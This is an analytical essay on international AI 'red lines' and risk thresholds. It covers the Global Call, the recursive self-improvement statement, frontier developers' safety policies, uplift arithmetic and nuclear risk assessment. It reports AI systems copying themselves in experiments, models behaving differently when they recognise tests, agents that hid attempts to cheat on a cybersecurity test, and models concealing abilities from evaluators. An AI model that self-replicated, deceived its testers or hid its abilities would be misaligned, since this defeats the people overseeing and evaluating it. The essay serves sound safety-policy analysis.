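The signatories come from a wider range of professions than the IDAIS signatories do. They include the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the climate scientist Jean Jouzel and a former head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Some work for frontier developers, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. Bengio and Ressa signed months before they became co-chairs of a UN panel that is not allowed to recommend such limits.

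The Call's text contains no red line. The organisers offer ten examples, from a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons to a ban on systems that people cannot immediately shut down, but say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line. Leaving the choice to later talks between scientists and diplomats made the Call easier to sign, but it makes the 300 signatures weak evidence of support for any one line.

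The organisers see more agreement than this, reporting that the same six subjects "surfaced independently" at every workshop they held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But the same campaign convened those workshops to discuss red lines, so the results are not very independent. The Future Society recorded notable support, but not full consensus, for the specific lines at the London workshop, which brought together 76 experts from 16 countries.

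On 24 September 2026, about three months before the deadline, CeSIA, The Future Society and the non-profit AI Safety Connect published a narrower appeal. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses the term for a loop in which each improved system makes further improvements. The signatories argued that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improvement would widen the gap. They also called for an independent authority with power over what companies do with AI internally, auditors who choose their own tests, and an international capacity to respond to incidents, including ways to shut systems down.

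By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, including FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and the former OpenAI researcher Katarina Slama. Far fewer signed than had signed the Global Call. The signatories did not say what counts as recursive self-improvement, whether "limit" means slowing it or stopping it, or what evidence would show that it had become safe. Their demand is closer to a capability threshold than to a strict red line, because it would lapse once the condition was met. They proposed that governments build a common, independently verified threshold from the limits that companies already set for themselves.

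### Has AI already copied itself?

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had already passed the red line on self-replication. They had given software for running commands on a computer to two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, and told the models to copy themselves. One model produced a separate, working copy in half of its trials and the other in nine out of ten.

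The UK's AISI tested the component skills separately and reached a more reassuring conclusion. It judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully under real-world conditions. To do so, a model would have to obtain its own files, find and pay for computers to run on, and keep its copies running while people tried to remove them. In tests that AISI published in 2025, the best models completed many of these tasks but had trouble passing cloud providers' identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

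Both findings can be right because they concern different situations. The Fudan models could access their own files, had a machine to run on and faced no one trying to stop them. AISI asked what a model could do without those advantages.

A model can score well on each stage of a task and still have a low chance of completing all of it. If a task has four stages, and the model has a 70% chance of passing each one after passing those before it, it succeeds about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Raising the chance at each stage to 90% raises overall success to about 66%, so moderate progress on the stages can produce rapid progress on the whole task. A model with a 24% chance per attempt would also succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 94% of the time, if nobody noticed the failures and intervened.

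Whether the Fudan models crossed the line depends on how the line is worded. The Beijing signatories wanted no system to be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers ordered the copying and supplied the machine and the software, so the experiment did not show copying without human approval or assistance. The Global Call's example leaves out assistance and forbids systems capable of replicating "without explicit human authorization". The models probably did cross that line, because a model that can copy itself when told to presumably has the technical ability to do so when nobody tells it.

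Xudong Pan, who led the Fudan study, signed the Shanghai statement, according to IDAIS, so the dispute is not between supporters and opponents of red lines. The OECD essay describes self-replication as one of the easier lines to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. That is partly true, since people can agree on what the Fudan models did. But the definition still needs to specify whether the model starts with its own files and money, which defences it faces, and how long a copy must survive.

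The question has become more pressing as agents have improved. In *UN*, El Cronista's report on a September 2026 conference, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Nicolas Moës of The Future Society say current models have "empirical capabilities" for self-replication. Without stated conditions, that claim could refer to a copy on a laboratory machine or to one that nobody can find.

### Where would self-improvement cross the line?

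The Beijing scientists put copying and improving in the same red line, but improvement is much harder to judge because it happens by degrees. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites the company's filing for a stock market listing. In the filing, Anthropic states that its model Claude writes over 90% of its own code and warns investors that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to the institute, METR found that this use of AI had nearly doubled the speed of development. The institute is campaigning against Anthropic and chose the most alarming evidence, though the filing it cites is Anthropic's own.

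None of this shows that Claude improves itself without people. Writing code is only part of AI research, which also involves choosing questions, designing experiments and deciding which model to train. Anthropic's staff still supervise the work. The London workshop discussed a different limit, a ban on systems that update their own *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training) while in operation. Whether a system crosses the red line depends on which wording is used.

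| Situation | Beijing line | Ban on self-updating weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code, and people direct and review the work | Not crossed, as long as AI still needs their help | Not crossed |
| AI designs and runs all the experiments, and people only approve each new model | Unclear, because people approve but hardly assist | Not crossed |
| AI trains a more capable successor that nobody approved | Crossed | Not crossed, if the successor is a separate model |
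| A model in use adjusts its own weights, with its developer's permission | Unclear, because people approve but may not assist | Crossed |

The ban on self-updating would be easy to check, but it would not cover what worries people most, which is AI systems building their own successors. It could also prohibit harmless systems, such as a film recommender that learns from each evening's viewing, unless it applied only to frontier models.

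The Beijing wording addresses the right danger but relies on human approval, which can become a formality. If AI agents propose a thousand changes a day, one reviewer working eight hours could explicitly approve them all while spending less than 30 seconds on each. Slama, quoted in the El Cronista report, warned that as AI replaces more parts of the process, it becomes extremely difficult to ensure that a system has the objective people want. A stricter line would require that the people who approve a new model can explain what changed and why, although no one has shown how to test that.

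According to The Future Society, participants in London raised the more basic objection that self-improvement is continuous and has already begun, so any limit will look arbitrary and will be politically and technically contentious. Disputes over the number are likely, but they don't rule out having a limit. Governments agreed on limits to global warming even though no single temperature stood out as the place to stop. Developers' own limits refer to how much AI speeds up research, which at least gives governments a quantity to negotiate.

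Concern about self-improvement extends beyond Western campaigners. The AI Safety in China newsletter's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control. This is some evidence that experts in both leading countries recognise the danger, but it does not show that either government would give up an advantage to prevent it.

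### How much deception is too much?

Some models already behave differently when they recognise a test, as the International AI Safety Report (2026) also found. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that concerns of this kind had been "only theoretical until this year". If the red line covered any deception, AI had crossed it before governments began to negotiate.

The Beijing signatories set a higher bar, under which a system crosses the line only if it can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to cross one of the other four lines. A chatbot that flatters a user does not qualify. A model that understates its knowledge of pathogens in one safety test comes close, and it crosses the line if it can do so in nearly every test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face hid their attempts to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The subject of that deception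 fits the definition, but investigators uncovered the attempts.

This line is awkward to apply because testers only find out about deception that failed, and a model that always deceived them successfully would look honest. If a model tries to mislead its testers in a fraction *d* of tests and they detect a fraction *c* of those attempts, they observe deception at a rate of *d* × *c*. They can't work out *d* from that rate alone. An observed rate of 2% could mean that the model tries to deceive them in 2% of tests and they catch every attempt, or that it tries in 40% and they catch one attempt in twenty.

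Testers could estimate *c* by training models to hide a known ability and measuring how often colleagues who have not been told about it find it. If the colleagues find the ability in 19 of 20 such models, a low rate of observed deception becomes more reassuring. The method assumes that deception that arises by itself resembles deception that researchers plant, which may be false for the most capable models. Still, it would make "consistently" measurable, since a model would cross the line if testers failed to detect its concealment more than an agreed share of the time.

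The wording also omits intent. A model that scores badly because its testers wrote poor instructions causes them to misunderstand its ability, just as a scheming model does. The effect may matter more for safety than the motive, since regulators would be equally wrong in both cases. The remedies differ, though, because better instructions would reveal a confused model's ability but might only help a scheming model hide its ability better.

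### The argument for red lines

The case that the Global Call's organisers and the OECD essay make can be put as an argument with five premises.

1. Some harms from advanced AI would be too large or too hard to reverse for people to learn from them afterwards.
2. Companies and countries that compete will not reliably prevent these harms on their own.
3. Rivals share an interest in preventing them, so they can agree on a short list of prohibitions.
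4. Experts can word the prohibitions precisely enough for testers to tell whether a system has crossed one.
5. The prohibitions would cost less than the harm they prevent.
6. Therefore, governments should agree on red lines before any system crosses them.

The first premise requires only that catastrophe be likely enough to be worth insuring against. LeCun rejects the evidence people usually offer for this premise. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), he has argued that the recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. He may be right about those incidents, since people stopped them and can learn from them, but the premise concerns failures that would leave nobody able to do either.

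Anthropic's record supports the second premise. The Future of Life Institute complains that in 2026 the company abandoned its promise to pause unsafe development, and treats this as bad faith. But even a sincere company puts itself at a serious disadvantage by keeping a promise that its competitors have not made, which is the reason for seeking a common rule.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* supports the third premise by citing treaties that rivals negotiated during the Cold War, including the ban on biological weapons. That treaty is only weakly encouraging, because it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The ban on chemical weapons, by contrast, came with a verification body, which has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States and China also agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI,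 should control nuclear weapons, but this required little of them, since neither had announced any wish to give AI that control. A limit on self-improvement would restrict work that leading companies are already doing, and President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Vague wording is the main objection to the fourth premise. The OECD essay proposes defining one boundary where a behaviour is clearly acceptable and another where it is clearly not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This should work for self-replication, where experts could settle the conditions one at a time. It works less well for power-seeking. The essay suggests forbidding actions that give a system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but an agent might do that by installing a useful program or renting more computing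 power for its user's project. Replacing "unduly" with "substantially" therefore still leaves a difficult judgement to make.

The fifth premise faces the problem of dual use. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council his company had relied on a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A strict capability line could have left the defenders with no such model. Supporters can propose a narrower ban in reply. The Global Call's example on cyberattacks would ban only the "uncontrolled release" of dangerous agents, so vetted defenders could keep using them. This protects the benefit but gives up the main advantage of a capability line, because the capability still exists and someone may steal or misuse it.

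Putting the burden of proof on developers could be even more expensive. Both the Beijing signatories and the OECD essay would require developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross a line. The essay concedes that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot do this and would have to redesign them. It compares this to nuclear power, where regulators set the required failure rate whether or not an operator knows how to achieve it. If applied strictly, red lines could take many existing models off the market. That may be justified if the danger is great enough, but people who signed a general call for red lines did not necessarily agree to it.

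Some scientists have asked for precautions that do not require agreement on where to set a red line. In October 2026, about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, proposed that developers initially isolate advanced models from outside networks, under independent oversight, and that an international body set containment standards. A government could adopt this proposal while experts still disagreed about what "able to" means. It would reduce the danger during testing, but someone would still have to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

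A final objection is that people redraw lines once AI reaches them. The texts give this some support, since the wording of two limits became more permissive as AI came closer to them. In 2024 the Beijing scientists said no system should be able to improve itself without human approval and assistance. The Global Call's later example, which cites those scientists, covers only systems that can "significantly" improve themselves without authorisation. On cyberattacks, the Beijing line forbids an ability, while the Call's example forbids an uncontrolled release.

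But redrawing a line is sometimes justified. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. The fear turned out to be exaggerated, and a permanent ban at that level would have prevented every useful model since. If nobody could correct a red line, an early mistake would do great harm, but a line offers little protection if a developer can move it by itself. An international agreement could require published evidence and the consent of other countries for any change, so that a company or state that wants to cross a line can't decide alone where it lies.

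## How a red line becomes a measurable threshold

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted no AI system to "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. To apply that red line, testers have to know how large an increase is substantial. This depends on how much extra risk society will accept and how much risk a given ability would add. Experts can agree on the first and still disagree widely on the second.

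### Risk, capability and computing power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares risk thresholds and capability thresholds with *training-compute thresholds*, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

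The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a possible source of systemic risk if its training compute exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to notify the American government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

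Developers can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, when its abilities can't yet be tested. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because two models trained with the same amount can learn very different things. It also becomes less reliable over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that once needed 10^25 operations would need only about 10^24 after two years and would fall below the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve closer examination.

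They consider risk the right quantity to use in principle, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Capability is easier to test, and it indicates danger better than compute does. They therefore suggest that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then build a *risk model*, which traces the steps from an AI capability to harm. Companies would use the risk model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers can compare a new AI model with it.

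When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies mostly skipped the first step. Companies asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or face good defences. It can also make thresholds inconsistent. A company might accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from bioweapons without noticing, because it never expressed the two in the same unit.

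A risk limit set in advance also prevents a company from seeing its results and then deciding they are acceptable. However, a company that can't change the limit has a reason to produce a lower risk estimate. Partly for this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

Whoever sets the limit must also decide how to treat harms of different sizes. An attack that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years and one that kills a million people once in a million years both cause an average of one death a year. A society may fear the second much more, since it might not recover. Regulators of other industries therefore often set several limits, so that the more people an accident would kill, the lower its permitted frequency.

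### How much uplift is too much?

A calculation shows how a risk threshold could determine a capability threshold. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a mass-casualty attack and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The baseline is 0.001 successful attacks a year, or one every 1,000 years. If society tolerates an additional 0.001 a year, AI can at most double each attacker's chance of success.

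In general, suppose *N* people attempt an attack each year, each with a chance *p* of succeeding without AI, and society tolerates *Δ* additional attacks a year. If AI multiplies each person's chance by *u*, it adds *Np*(*u* − 1) attacks a year on average. The highest permitted uplift *u* is therefore 1 + *Δ*/(*Np*).

| Attempts a year | Expected attacks a year without AI | Highest permitted uplift |
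|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 11-fold |
| 100 | 0.001 | 2-fold |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.1-fold |

These figures are only illustrative. Nobody knows the real ones, partly because most people who consider such an attack presumably give up early and leave no record. If *N* and *p* could each be ten times higher or lower than in the example, the permitted uplift could be anywhere from 1.01-fold to 101-fold. Two experts who agree on the tolerated risk and on every test result could therefore still disagree about whether a model that triples an attacker's chances exceeds the limit.

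Safeguards also affect the permitted uplift. Suppose the model's refusals and the developer's checks on users stop nine out of ten attackers from getting any help. Only ten of the 100 attackers then benefit, so the permitted uplift in the middle row rises from 2-fold to 11-fold. A developer can therefore release a more capable model at the same risk if its safeguards work.

That option largely disappears with open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, conclude that such models should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability. Attackers can remove a model's refusals by training it on a few harmful examples, which they can get the model itself to write. Once a professional team has done this, it can publish the altered version for people without those skills. Tse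 and colleagues therefore want developers to test the most dangerous version that a well-equipped group could make from the released files.

AI might also lead more people to attempt an attack. If it brought in another 100 attackers, each with the same 1 in 100,000 chance of success, they would use up the whole allowance of 0.001 attacks even if the model improved nobody's chances. An uplift study would not measure this effect, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

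Uplift is also hard to measure. No study could observe a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, so researchers have to use an easier, harmless task. If 20% of people complete that task without AI, then by the usual statistical standards a study needs about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling, but about 6,500 in each to detect a 1.1-fold increase. The strictest threshold in the table would be practically impossible to test. Even with a very large study, researchers would have to assume that uplift on the harmless task equals uplift on a real attack.

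The calculation is still useful because it separates a political choice, the tolerated 0.001, from factual estimates that specialists can debate and improve. It also shows which estimates matter most. For example, better intelligence about the number of attackers might help more in setting a threshold than another round of model tests.

### What came of the Seoul pledges

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments and companies promised to set such limits. Sixteen companies agreed to define the thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately reduced, would be "deemed intolerable". Koessler and colleagues report that the companies could base these thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the circumstances in which people use a model. In a separate statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they intended to identify the thresholds at which the risks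 from frontier AI would be severe without suitable safeguards.

The companies partly kept their promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including ten of the original 16 signatories. Nearly all published policies include triggers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Bengio and colleagues found that the policies otherwise differ considerably. Developers define danger levels differently, test at different intervals and leave different margins between a worrying result and the threshold. Some would consider deleting a model that proved too dangerous, while others promise only to pause.

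Most companies named AI abilities that worry them, but the pledge did not require them to state what probability of disaster they would tolerate. A company could comply by writing down any threshold it chose.

The ministers achieved less. They had hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported more than two years after the Seoul summit, developers were still setting the thresholds themselves, with no outside verification. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, so they make many of the decisions about when a model is too dangerous to release.

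The EU has gone furthest in formalising the promise. Its Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to set clear, measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify, and to explain how the thresholds guide their decisions, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The Code calls these thresholds *systemic risk tiers*. A developer must normally define them in terms of what its model can do and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Developers still write the tiers themselves, and METR (2025) published an example policy, based mainly on the Code, with placeholder sections for a company to complete.

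Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to help both groups fulfil their pledges with *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They drew on two workshops with people from universities, companies, governments and civil society, although the participants did not necessarily endorse the result. The recommendations cover eight kinds of risk, including deception, discrimination and economic disruption, which most companies' thresholds leave out. Because data are scarce, the researchers advise aiming for thresholds that are good enough to use now and improving them later. This is sensible because the danger may arrive before the evidence does, but a company could use the same advice to excuse a vague threshold.

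### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each danger. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have effective safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing such a model, and must halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI was still applying this version in late October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

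The table compares how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese framework describe the danger from biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced but still useful for comparison, used numbered levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes a biological red line from the July 2025 edition of the Chinese framework.

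| Threshold | What the model would have to do | Where evaluators could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | How much assistance is meaningful |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention | Whether the expert could have succeeded without it |
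| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025) | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 (2025) | Substantially improve the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources | Which states qualify, and how to test this without one |
| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level (2025) | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | How many such actors there are and how likely they are to succeed |
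| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, red line (2025) | Lower the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents | How much lower, and compared with what |
| EU Code, risk tiers | Whatever the developer specifies in measurable terms | Whether another developer's tiers would give the same verdict |

The companies broadly agree about whom to worry about first. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CBRN-3 both concern people with only basic training, and the next levels concern experts or states. But the frameworks differ on which results are a reason to stop. A red line in the Chinese framework can lead to restrictions on development or release, whereas OpenAI may release a model at its High level once it has adequate safeguards. An international table that matched "High" to "red" would therefore be misleading.

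Tse and colleagues adopt the red and yellow lines from the second edition of the Chinese framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026. The lines divide models into a green zone of broadly acceptable risk, a yellow zone of tolerable risk and a red zone of unacceptable risk. British safety regulators have long used much the same three categories, and they require operators in the middle one to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They attach probabilities to the boundaries in some industries, but Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement of a model's abilities, its likely users, the conditions of its use and society's defences.

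The yellow line corresponds to an early-warning threshold. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) set out the idea before the first edition of the framework and proposed that models below the line should need only basic testing, much as the IDAIS scientists had suggested in Venice. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that most of the models it tested were already in the yellow zone for persuasion. When a warning applies to most models on the market, regulators also need to know how close each model is to the red line to judge which ones need attention.

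### Would two evaluators reach the same verdict?

OpenAI's wording for novices has a clear advantage because it compares every model with the same baseline, the tools of 2021. If evaluators instead compared each model only with the previous one, they could find a modest 1.2-fold uplift each time, even though ten successive models had together multiplied an attacker's chances by more than six. However, two evaluators could agree that a model triples a novice's success on a laboratory task and still disagree about whether this is "meaningful". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it attaches no probability to that harm, so evaluators can't use the uplift calculation to settle what "meaningful" means.

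The cybersecurity levels depend on an even finer distinction. One route to High is automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, while one route to Critical involves new strategies against "hardened" ones. Assessors might disagree about which category a bank's network belongs to. Their judgment matters because only the Critical level requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards.

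OpenAI has also paraphrased its own definition in a way that may loosen it. Its framework requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "without human intervention". When OpenAI declared in September 2026 that Astra met the threshold, it described a model that can do so without a person guiding each step. If a person stepped in twice during a long attack, the model would fit the second description but not the first. The looser reading makes the threshold easier to reach, so in this case it led to a stricter verdict, but a company could equally choose the reading that spares it a delay.

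In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities. This amounts to a third possible verdict, besides "reached" and "not reached", and evaluators will need it often. Two evaluators could have the same evidence and agree that a model has a 30% chance of being over the threshold, yet one would clear it because the threshold had probably not been reached, while the other would restrict it because a 30% chance was too high. A usable threshold therefore also has to specify how sure evaluators must be, and whether they must be sure that the threshold has been reached or that it has not.

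The most precise wording in OpenAI's framework concerns self-improvement. A model is Critical if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Evaluators can check dates, although they may disagree about what counts as a new generation. But OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. If a generation takes four weeks and evaluators wait three months, three generations will have appeared before they can confirm that the model is Critical. The framework's alternative is a leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which could give earlier notice but is much harder to judge.

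Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which combines probability with severity. Its evaluators would have to estimate the number of attackers and their chances of success. Depending on those two estimates, the permitted uplift ranges from 1.01-fold to 101-fold. Better wording cannot remove disagreement about the estimates, because they concern facts outside the laboratory.

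*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* has the opposite difficulty. It names the benchmarks for its biological red line, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which test biological knowledge and research skills. Two competent teams that ran them under the same conditions should get almost the same score. But these scores, like those on DualChem, are only indirect evidence of how much a model would help an attacker, so evaluators would still have to judge whether the model had crossed the red line.

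Governments could measure how well evaluators agree by giving several teams the same test results and comparing their verdicts. The percentage of matching verdicts would overstate agreement, because most models are clearly safe and teams would often match by chance. Suppose two teams judge the same 100 models and each finds that ten cross the threshold, but only five of those models are on both lists. The teams agree on 90 verdicts, though they would have agreed on about 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the eight extra agreements by the 18 that were possible and gives 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

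Drafters could get much better agreement by replacing adjectives with specific conditions. For example, a model might cross the threshold if twice as many biology graduates complete a named harmless procedure within eight weeks when they have the model as when they have only the tools available in 2021. Two teams could hardly interpret that differently. The drawback is that the threshold would cover only one procedure and one kind of user, and a developer could train its model to fail at that task. Using several procedures and keeping some of them secret would reduce the problem, but governments would then have to trust whoever kept the secret.

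### The case for and against one international number

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed something close to a single number for developers to compare their models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction.

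The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reports Pachocki's published figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A newer model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. These figures mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text (strictly, the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the newer model. OpenAI expects the further abilities at about 50%.

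Pachocki proposed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's leaders took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the leaders want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They did not propose a figure, and no other developer had publicly agreed to the plan when The Vanguard USA described it.

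The argument for a common number is strongest where companies compete. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and it cites the burden of that decision as a reason for shared standards. If every developer had to stop at the same point, none would fall behind the others by being careful. A single number would also be easy to compare across countries and harder to reinterpret than words like "meaningful" or "hardened". Companies would, however, lose their current freedom to change their safety rules on their own. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its framework just after Astra had come near the Critical level. The revision may well make the rules stricter, but OpenAI did not need anyone else's consent to make it.

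Perplexity, however, is a questionable choice for that number. Pachocki himself notes that developers use different test texts and training data, that the measure does not correspond directly to particular tasks, and that a model that reasons at length can become more capable without any fall in perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous system. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal computer code, so outsiders cannot check its figures. If it shared the code, other developers' models might learn it and score better without being more capable. An independent body could keep a secret test text, but a model's skill at predicting that text would still be little indication of whether it helps someone make a virus.

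A number that measured danger more directly would raise other objections. Societies differ in how well they can withstand an attack, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the same model can be above the threshold in one and below it in another. The UN panel notes that countries in the Global South are especially vulnerable to AI misuse because they have fewer defences. People can download an open-weight model anywhere, so a global limit that suited the best-protected countries would expose the others to a risk they had not accepted. Lowering the limit to suit the least protected would deny everyone models that most countries could use safely.

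Governments would also have to divide the total allowed risk among models, much as they would divide a carbon budget among countries, and a newcomer would ask why earlier firms had received most of it. Without such a division, if ten developers each released a model that added 0.001 attacks a year, the world would face 0.01 more attacks a year, even though every developer had respected the limit.

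These objections apply mainly to a single capability threshold. They are weaker against a single worldwide level of tolerated risk, from which specialists would derive a capability threshold for each danger, with stricter ones for open-weight models. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate authority to define acceptable risk, and nuclear regulators already work from numerical safety goals. The derived thresholds would still be uncertain, but people could see why they changed. If new evidence showed that 200 people a year attempt an attack rather than 100, the permitted uplift in the earlier example would fall from 2-fold to 1.5-fold, even though society still tolerated the same level of risk. A government that wanted to keep the 2-fold limit would have to admit that it was accepting twice as many additional attacks.

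## How nuclear experts set safety goals and test-detection thresholds

Nuclear regulators have stated a limit on how often they will tolerate a severe accident, which most AI developers have not done. But people who cite nuclear technology as a model for AI are often thinking of the global network that detects weapons tests. A reactor *safety goal* limits the frequency of severe accidents, which are so rare that experts have to calculate whether a plant meets the goal. A *detection threshold* is the smallest explosion that a network can reliably find and identify, and experts can check it against real explosions.

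### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Engineers can't wait for meltdowns to learn how often they occur, so they use *probabilistic risk assessment*. They break an accident into steps, estimate the chance of each from experience with pumps, valves and generators, and multiply the results. An *event tree* sets out the possible sequences of steps. Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years, and its emergency generators then fail one time in 100. When the generators fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam also fails one time in ten, and the core overheats. When the core overheats, the containment building fails to hold the radioactive material one time in ten.

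| What happens after the power loss | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generators work | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | No damage |
| Generators fail, steam-driven pump works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0009 | No damage |
| Both fail, containment holds | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.00009 | Core damage |
| Both fail, containment fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001 | Core damage and a large release |

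The last two rows add up to 0.0001, or one core damage accident in 10,000 *reactor-years* (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Engineers use a *fault tree* to estimate the chance that the generators fail. It works backwards from the failure to its possible causes, such as a blocked fuel line or a valve that a worker left shut.

The result can be badly wrong if the engineers overlook a cause that several failures share. Suppose a flood strikes the same plant once in 1,000 years and disables both the generators and the pump. The flood alone would then cause core damage ten times as often as everything in the table.

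The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of 1975. It took three years and cost $3 million, according to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it with Saul Levine, an official at the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. Some of Levine's colleagues wanted figures that would prove reactors safe by comparison with other disasters. The team estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. According to the study's executive summary, 100 reactors were about as unlikely to cause an accident killing 1,000 people as a meteorite was to kill that many.

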